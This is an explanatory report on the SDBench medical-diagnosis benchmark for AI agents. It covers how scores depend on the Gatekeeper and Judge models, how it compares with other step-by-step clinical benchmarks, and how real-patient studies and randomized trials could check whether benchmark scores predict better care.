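The Gatekeeper model needs the full case file, so every exercise sends a patient's record to whichever company runs the model. PhysioNet has treated sending restricted records to an outside company's model service as sharing them. Before using the default OpenRouter connection with the emergency cases, a tester should find out which services the agreement allows. The synthetic cases don't raise this issue because they don't describe real patients.

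### The order of work

Using the validation cases to choose between versions of a system would inflate the published score, because those cases count toward it.

Suppose two runs of the same agent on 304 cases typically differ on 40 of them. By a rough calculation, a developer who tried ten equally good versions on those cases and kept the best would gain about seven cases, or two percentage points, from luck alone. To avoid this, a developer can set aside part of the train split for choosing between versions and leave the validation and test splits alone until the end.

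The next step is to choose a configuration, which sets the Gatekeeper and the Judge, and to record the exact version of each model and prompt. It then makes sense to repeat a published result before testing anything new. The obvious choice is the baseline agent on GPT-5, which got 78.9% of the journal cases right, or about 240 of 304. If repeated runs disagree on 40 cases, a faithful rerun should usually get between 228 and 252 right (75% to 83%). A result of 70% would suggest that the setup differs from Microsoft's, perhaps in the split, the configuration or the version of GPT-5.

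After that, the tester runs every agent on every chosen case without changing anything partway through. The tester should decide in advance how to handle exercises that end without a diagnosis. For example, an agent that uses up its allowed turns without naming a disease should be marked wrong, but if the internet connection is lost, the exercise should be resumed. Dropping all unfinished exercises would remove some of the cases the agent found hardest.

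The next step is costing, with the same price table for every agent. The last step is the report, which should state the split, the configuration and the date of the run along with the scores. The date matters because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name.

### Why a new Gatekeeper or Judge breaks the comparison

A different Judge can change a score even when every diagnosis stays the same. Suppose an agent gets 240 of the 304 journal cases right, and 24 of its other answers receive a grade of 3. A slightly more lenient Judge that raises half of those to a 4 would lift the agent's accuracy from 78.9% to 82.9%, about as much as MAI-DxO added to GPT-5.

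Regrading the saved diagnoses with both Judges would reveal the shift, but someone who has only the published percentage can't do this.

A different Gatekeeper distorts the results more, because it changes the evidence. With another model, the invented IgG4 level for the 63-year-old woman with breathlessness might have been high instead of normal. MAI-DxO might then have ordered different tests, and regrading its answer couldn't correct for that.

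*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024), another benchmark, gives some idea of the size of this effect. It has one language model play the doctor and another the patient. With GPT-4 as the doctor, the score was 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient, 48% when GPT-3.5 did and 46% when Mixtral did. With only 107 cases, these differences could be chance, but they are about as large as many of the gaps people use to rank models.

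If a company withdraws the model that served as Gatekeeper, new scores are no longer exactly comparable with old ones. Running one agent under both configurations while both still work gives an estimate of the shift, but that estimate may not hold for other agents. A cautious agent that orders many tests missing from the file receives more invented results, so a new Gatekeeper will affect it more. It is safest to rerun all the agents under the new configuration and compare only those scores.

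### Rebuilds made before the release

Some developers built their own versions of the panel without waiting for Microsoft. The Swarm Corporation wrote an open-source one, *Open-MAI-Dx-Orchestrator*, from the 2025 preprint, using its own software for coordinating AI agents. The company says its version faithfully reproduces the preprint's methodology and adds features.

To confirm that a panel running on o3 gets 79.9% or 85.5% of the cases right, a team would have needed the 304 cases in Microsoft's format and the same Gatekeeper and Judge. Microsoft had not released these before October 2026. No rebuild is known to have matched the published scores, and a high score on other cases would not have confirmed them.

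With the release, a tester can now install a rebuilt panel as the diagnostic agent and test it properly. On GPT-5 and the journal cases, the panel should score about four points higher than the baseline agent and cost about $3,000 less per case. The saving is easier to confirm than the higher score because two runs of the same agent can differ by about four points, as the earlier calculation showed.

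If a panel with independently written prompts achieved similar gains, the general design would explain them. If it achieved none, the original gains might depend on details of Microsoft's instructions, or the new prompts might be worse written. Researchers would need Microsoft's own prompts to distinguish between those two explanations.

### Other step-by-step benchmarks

AgentClinic uses roles similar to those in SDBench. One model plays the patient, another reports test results, and a moderator decides whether the doctor's diagnosis is correct. Schmidgall and colleagues adapted many of the cases from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, so that the doctor has to interview the patient. Having to ask for the facts made these questions much harder. In the worst cases, a model's accuracy fell to less than a tenth of its accuracy on the original questions.

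AgentClinic limits the length of the consultation and charges nothing for tests. With up to 20 turns, GPT-4 got 52% of the cases right. With ten turns it got 25%, partly because it sometimes ran out of turns before giving a diagnosis. With 30 turns it got 43%, possibly because the longer conversation was harder to use. A turn limit discourages aimless questioning, but a question about the patient's diet counts the same as a brain MRI, so the benchmark can't show whether a model wastes money.

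*ED-Copilot* (Sun, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) measures tests by time rather than money. Its benchmark, MIMIC-ED-Assist, is built from records of emergency patients. The AI system suggests laboratory tests one group at a time, aiming to predict critical outcomes such as death while keeping the wait short. The researchers' system cut the average wait from four hours to two and predicted outcomes more accurately than the comparison methods.

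MIMIC-ED-Assist takes delay into account, which SDBench doesn't penalize, but it doesn't test whether a system can identify the patient's disease. Knowing that a patient is likely to die without intensive care helps a busy emergency department decide whom to see first, but it doesn't require a diagnosis. A system that does well on one benchmark could easily do badly on the other.

In *Evolving Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a diagnostic agent in a simulator they built, called DiagGym. DiagGym is a model trained on hospital records that produces a plausible result for any examination an agent requests. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many cases and behavior that leads to good outcomes is strengthened. When agents had to manage the whole work-up, theirs had 15% higher diagnostic accuracy than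 the systems they compared it with. It also scored 23% higher on a measure of agreement with the recommended examinations, which penalizes both missing and unnecessary ones.

The accompanying test set, DiagBench, has 750 cases with examination recommendations that physicians checked. For 99 other cases, physicians wrote 973 criteria for judging the diagnostic process, about ten per case. SDBench has no equivalent, because it scores only the final diagnosis and the total cost. The weakness of the training method is that an agent may learn patterns specific to the simulator. If DiagGym produces clearer results than a real laboratory would, an agent trained in it could learn to rely on a single test, and testing the agent in the same simulator wouldn't reveal the problem.

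*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) describes VivaBench, which focuses on the reasoning between the first symptom and the diagnosis. It imitates an oral exam with 1,762 cases that physicians curated. Models did well when they received a full description of the patient and considerably worse when they had to ask for it. They often fixed on their first idea, ordered unsuitable tests or stopped too early.

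*ER-Reason* examines how a judgment changes as evidence arrives. Its reasoning test has 194 cases written by physicians, with 2,555 annotations by two emergency physicians. Three measures compare the model's individual updates to a diagnosis, its whole sequence of updates, and its final diagnosis with the physicians' conclusions. A model could therefore lose marks despite a correct diagnosis if it overreacted to a weak finding along the way, which SDBench wouldn't detect.

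CPC-Bench uses the same kind of journal case as SDBench but has no priced steps. Buckley and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, which draws on 7,102 conferences published since 1923. Given the case presentations from 377 recent conferences, o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first 60% of the time, outperforming a group of 20 physicians. It chose a suitable next test in 98% of cases.

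o3 did better on SDBench, where it got 78.6% right, even though it started from only a few sentences. The cases and the grading differ, but a more important reason is probably that an agent on SDBench can order the test that settles the diagnosis, such as a biopsy, and read the result. The presentation in a CPC normally stops before that test, because the discussant is supposed to work out the diagnosis. Revealing a case step by step makes it harder to suspect the right disease, but an agent that does suspect it can then confirm it.

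The table compares these designs with SDBench and with *MedAction*, the 2026 work that priced tests at Medicare's rates:

| Benchmark | Source of cases | How information is released | Price or other limit | Who was compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDBench | Journal cases and emergency admissions | Gatekeeper answers specific requests | Dollars per visit and test | Language models, MAI-DxO, generalists |
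| AgentClinic | Exam questions, journal image quizzes, hospital records | Separate models play the patient and report tests | Number of turns | Language models |
| MIMIC-ED-Assist | Emergency records | Laboratory results, one group at a time | Waiting time | ED-Copilot and other prediction methods |
| DiagGym and DiagBench | Hospital records | A trained model produces each result | No price; physicians' recommendations as the standard | A trained agent, language models, prompted agents |
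| VivaBench | Cases curated by physicians | The agent asks, examines and investigates | No price | Language models |
| *ER-Reason* | Cases written by physicians | Evidence accumulates over the case | No price | Models, against physicians' judgments |
| *MedAction* | 100 difficult cases | Tests over several turns | Medicare prices | Language models |
| CPC-Bench | Journal cases | Case presentation given at the start | No price | Language models and physicians |

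Of these, only SDBench has both a dollar price for each test and a comparison with physicians who worked through the same exercise. Having both is the main reason to use it despite the licenses and credentials it requires.

### Which one to use

SDBench with the baseline agent is a good choice for comparing language models if the tester runs both case sets and reports them separately. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5 on the journal cases but higher on the emergency cases, so either set alone would have given a misleading ranking. A second, fuller prompt is also worth adding, because the short one may have caused GPT-5.5's low score. If the tester can't get the license or the credentials, VivaBench offers many more cases, but it can't show what the tests would have cost.

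Someone developing an agent needs some cases for practice and others kept out of its training. SDBench's train split works for practice if the developer is only adjusting instructions. For reinforcement learning, a simulator such as DiagGym is more suitable than the emergency set, which has just 163 development cases, because an agent that attempts the same patients repeatedly can start to memorize them. The finished agent should then be tested on cases from a different source, with test results that the simulator didn't produce. For example, an agent trained in DiagGym could be tested on SDBench's journal cases.

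A developer who cares more about common illnesses could add another PhysioNet set of 2,400 real patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis or an inflamed gallbladder. An agent can gather information interactively there too. The developer shouldn't tell the agent which four conditions are possible, because it could then be right at least a quarter of the time by always naming the most common one.

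The best benchmark for studying test ordering depends on how you define a good order. SDBench suits questions about cost, and MIMIC-ED-Assist suits questions about waiting time. DiagBench is better for checking whether a particular test was sensible when the agent ordered it, because physicians judged the process and could identify a poor work-up even if the agent reached the right diagnosis by luck.

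A researcher could also combine these approaches by asking physicians to review a sample of SDBench transcripts and mark each test as useful, reasonable or wasteful. The reviews would show whether an agent that spent little on tests had left out wasteful tests or necessary ones, which can't be determined from the total cost alone. If each transcript had eight tests and each test took a minute to judge, one reviewer would need about 13 hours for 100 transcripts.

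## Checking a score against real patients

A high SDBench score would matter to a hospital if it predicted more correct diagnoses among ordinary patients, fewer needless tests, earlier treatment and no added harm. The benchmark covers only part of this:

| What would matter in care | What SDBench records |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses among ordinary patients | Accuracy on difficult journal cases and on emergency patients ill enough to admit |
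| Fewer needless tests | The total price of the tests, but not which ones the patient needed |
| Earlier treatment | Nothing, because every result arrives in the next message |
| No added harm | Nothing, because the exercise ends with the diagnosis |

Researchers could check part of the prediction without any AI. A hospital group could have 100 of its doctors work through SDBench cases, then look up how often colleagues later changed those doctors' diagnoses of real patients. If the high scorers had far fewer diagnoses changed, after allowing for how ill their patients were, the benchmark would be measuring something useful about doctors.

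That result might not apply to language models. A doctor who scores well can usually examine patients too, but a model with the same score may not be able to, so researchers need to study models separately with real patients.

### Records of real emergency patients

The emergency study mentioned earlier, which Brodeur and colleagues published in *Science* in April 2026, used the records of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1-preview model outscored physicians by 67% to 55%. At each of three points between triage (when staff decide how urgently a patient needs care) and admission, the model had only the information the doctors had at the time.

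KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes one of the cases. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs improved at first and then got worse, and the medical team suspected the medication wasn't working. The model suggested that a history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart, might explain the decline, and this proved correct.

Nobody had edited these records into a teaching case. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, concluded that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". This is good evidence that models can use ordinary hospital notes. Rodman doubted that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital.

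However, hospital staff had already gathered the facts for the model. SDBench makes an agent ask for the facts, but it simulates the patient. Neither study shows whether a model can get the facts from a real person.

The comparison also involved only two physicians. In the 2025 SDBench study, the best of the 21 physicians was about twice as accurate as the average, so two physicians could easily be unrepresentative.

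The lupus case also shows that a correct diagnosis doesn't necessarily lead to earlier treatment. The model received the record after the hospital had treated the patient, so its suggestion couldn't change anything. If it had suggested lupus while the patient was still being diagnosed, that might have made little difference if the team was two hours from thinking of it themselves, but it could have mattered a great deal if they were two days away. To find out, researchers would have to record when the right treatment began, with and without the model's help.

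### AMIE's conversations before a clinic visit

Google has tested AMIE, its conversational medical AI, with real patients in a study that also took place at Beth Israel. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) described the work in March, and *The Lancet* published the study in October.

The study enrolled 100 adults who had booked a visit with their primary care provider about a new complaint. According to MedPath's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, which reproduces the study's registry entry, each patient talked with AMIE under supervision less than a week before the visit. AMIE took the patient's history by text chat and offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the provider. Assessors then compared AMIE's diagnoses and proposed treatment plans with the providers'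 without knowing which were which, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI (AMIE) in Urgent Care* (2026).

Unlike the model in the emergency study, AMIE had to question people who might forget a symptom, describe it vaguely or misunderstand the question. SDBench's Gatekeeper removes most of that difficulty because it answers in clinical language from a complete file.

Every patient in the study talked with AMIE, so there was no comparison group. The study can show that such conversations are practical and how AMIE's conclusions compare with a provider's, but not whether the conversations improved the patients' care.

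The providers' diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE either. They received AMIE's output from the conversation before the visit and reported that it was useful and left them better prepared. According to Tundra Space, another copy of the registry entry, the material for the comparison would be generated afterward and shown to neither the patient nor the physician. But the conversation itself could still influence a provider's diagnosis, through the output or through a patient who mentioned a disease AMIE had suggested.

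The patients were also fairly easy to interview, much easier than a confused patient in an emergency department would be. The study excluded visits related to pregnancy or psychiatric concerns, and people whose health record didn't list English as their primary language, according to the eligibility rules on Syfrah. Participants were also well enough to type and to wait up to several days for an appointment.

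A study of 100 patients can't rule out uncommon harms. Even if none of the conversations led to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, or about 300 patients a year in a clinic with 10,000 such visits. Clinicians also supervised these conversations, so the rate without supervision could be higher.

### The planned study of MAI-DxO

Microsoft has arranged to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel too. Patients will receive their usual care, from triage to discharge or admission. Those who consent will also interact with MAI-DxO, and Microsoft and its partners will compare the system's recommendations with the doctors' decisions, according to Punto Informatico. Dominic King of Microsoft AI wants it to be the largest study of its kind, covering both emergency departments and urgent care centers.

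The study had not begun in October 2026. *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (Spider's Web, 2026) reported that King told The Verge it could start within the next few months.

This study could fill one of SDBench's largest gaps by including people who turn out to have nothing serious. With several thousand of them, the researchers could estimate how often MAI-DxO wrongly suspects a dangerous disease.

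The researchers could also test the simulation directly, because SDBench's emergency cases come from the same hospital. MAI-DxO got 80.3% of those cases right. They could run the same version with live patients and calculate its accuracy for those whom the doctors admit. If it got only 60% right, the most likely explanation would be that real patients are harder to diagnose than a Gatekeeper's case file, although the hospital's patients and records will also have changed since 2019.

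The researchers say they will also test how well the system triages patients in the waiting room, which SDBench doesn't measure. A system could diagnose most patients correctly and still misjudge who should be seen first. A triage nurse needs to recognize that someone with crushing chest pain can't wait, whatever the cause turns out to be.

Evaluating how well MAI-DxO chooses tests will be harder, because the patients receive usual care. If it chooses a CT scan that the doctors don't order, there will be no result, and no Gatekeeper to invent one. The researchers can ask experts whether the scan was a good idea, but they can't see what MAI-DxO would have done next.

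This problem grows with each step. If the doctors have a 70% chance of ordering each test that MAI-DxO requests, independent of the other tests, they will order all four tests in a four-test plan only 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The researchers could instead give MAI-DxO the results of whatever tests the doctors ordered, but it would then benefit from the doctors' choices, as the model in the emergency study did.

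Disagreements about the diagnosis can be just as hard to settle. If doctors diagnose indigestion and send the patient home, but MAI-DxO flags a possible blood clot, a return visit with a clot would show that the system was right, while no return visit would be only weak evidence that it was wrong.

Who sees the recommendations also matters. Inc. Russia reports that consenting patients will receive MAI-DxO's recommendations alongside standard care. A patient who reads "possible blood clot" will probably tell the doctor, who may then order a scan. That could help the patient, but the doctor's decision would no longer show what usual care is like without the system.

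Hiding MAI-DxO's recommendations from everyone would keep them from affecting the comparison, but withholding them would be indefensible if MAI-DxO detected a heart attack that the staff had missed. The study therefore needs a rule for when to warn the doctors, and its report should include the number of warnings and how many were correct.

### Can a model be accurate and still stop too early?

The emergency study suggests that models work well with limited information. KIOS reports that earlier models struggled to handle uncertainty and produce a differential diagnosis, and describes the new results as a large improvement. But Rao and colleagues (2026), in *JAMA Network Open*, reportedly found that language models settle on a diagnosis too early. Models showed a similar tendency on VivaBench, the benchmark modeled on oral exams.

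These findings are compatible, because a model can often be right and still stop too soon. Suppose 100 people have chest pain. Five are having a heart attack, and the other 95 have the same harmless muscle strain. A model that immediately diagnoses everyone with a strain is right 95% of the time, but it misses all five heart attacks, which could be fatal. A doctor who first tests everyone for heart damage finds all five heart attacks but mistakes 15 of the strains for some other harmless condition, so the doctor is right only 85% of the time.

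SDBench penalizes such a model more than this example does, because nearly all of its patients have something that needs a diagnosis. At Beth Israel, where many patients will have minor problems, a model with this habit could still have high overall accuracy. The researchers should list the dangerous diseases in advance and report separately how many cases of them MAI-DxO and the doctors missed.

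### What a randomized trial would add

David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told KIOS that the open question is how to introduce such a model into clinical work in ways that improve care. Answering it requires a study in which the model's advice can affect what doctors do, with a comparison group whose doctors don't get the advice:

| Study | Who gathers the facts | Can the AI's advice change care? |
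|---|---|---|
| SDBench | The AI, from a simulated patient | No |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Hospital staff, before the study | No |
| AMIE at Beth Israel | The AI, from a real patient | Yes, through the output the provider receives and what the patient says, but there is no comparison group |
| MAI-DxO at Beth Israel | The AI, from a real patient | Only if patients pass it on or the staff receive a warning |
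| A randomized trial | Doctors and the AI together | Yes, and there is a comparison group |

In a randomized trial, doctors would see MAI-DxO's advice for a randomly chosen group of patients. Randomizing whole shifts would be better than randomizing individual patients, because a doctor who has just seen the system suggest a rare disease may think of it again with the next patient, even without the system's advice.

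The trial would count the tests patients actually had, which can differ from those the system recommends, for example when the doctor overrules it. Doctors may be especially reluctant to skip a scan on a computer's recommendation, since they would be held responsible for a missed tumor.

The trial would also measure what the hospital and the insurer really spent. A simulated saving could shrink a great deal on the way, as in this invented example:

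| | Change in cost per patient |
|---|---|
| **Saving predicted by the simulation** | **−$1,000** |
| Scans that doctors skip on the system's advice | −$400 |
| Tests they add because the system mentioned a rare disease | +$250 |
| Follow-up of chance findings from the added tests | +$50 |
| **Saving measured in the trial** | **−$100** |

The trial might also find a larger saving than the simulation predicted. SDBench's bill leaves out treatment, so it would not include the money saved if better diagnoses prevented a few long hospital stays. The trial should therefore add up all spending for perhaps 90 days after the first visit.

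A third outcome is the share of diagnoses that doctors later overturn. SDBench compares an answer with a published diagnosis, but in a trial nobody has the answer in advance, and some mistakes are discovered only when the patient returns. Mistakes will be missed if patients never see another doctor, so the researchers should contact every patient after the same interval. Reviewers who don't know whether the doctor had AI advice should then decide whether the first diagnosis was wrong.

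More correct diagnoses don't always make patients healthier. An extra scan may find a slow-growing tumor that would never have caused trouble, and surgery to remove it could do more harm than good. So the trial also needs to record how soon patients received the right treatment, how many had complications from tests, and how many needed intensive care or died.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose doctors overturn 10% of diagnoses under usual care and the system lowers this to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group. Randomizing by shift could double that, because patients on the same shift share doctors and so tend to have similar results. Detecting a rise in serious harm from 1% to 1.5% would take about 7,700 patients per group, even if patients were randomized individually. The AMIE study took about a year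 with 100 patients, so a trial on this scale would need many clinics and much less supervision per patient.

By the time a trial finished, the model would probably be out of date. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, favors putting a system into use, finding where it fails, fixing it and repeating the process, according to Punto Informatico. That is a good way to improve software, but if Microsoft changed MAI-DxO every month during a year-long trial, the result would be an average over a dozen different systems.

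The researchers could keep one version fixed for the main comparison and run both it and its replacement on SDBench, using the same Gatekeeper and Judge. A clear drop in accuracy would be a good reason to reject the replacement. A similar or higher score would justify a small supervised trial, but it couldn't show that doctors would follow the replacement's advice as often or that it was equally safe.
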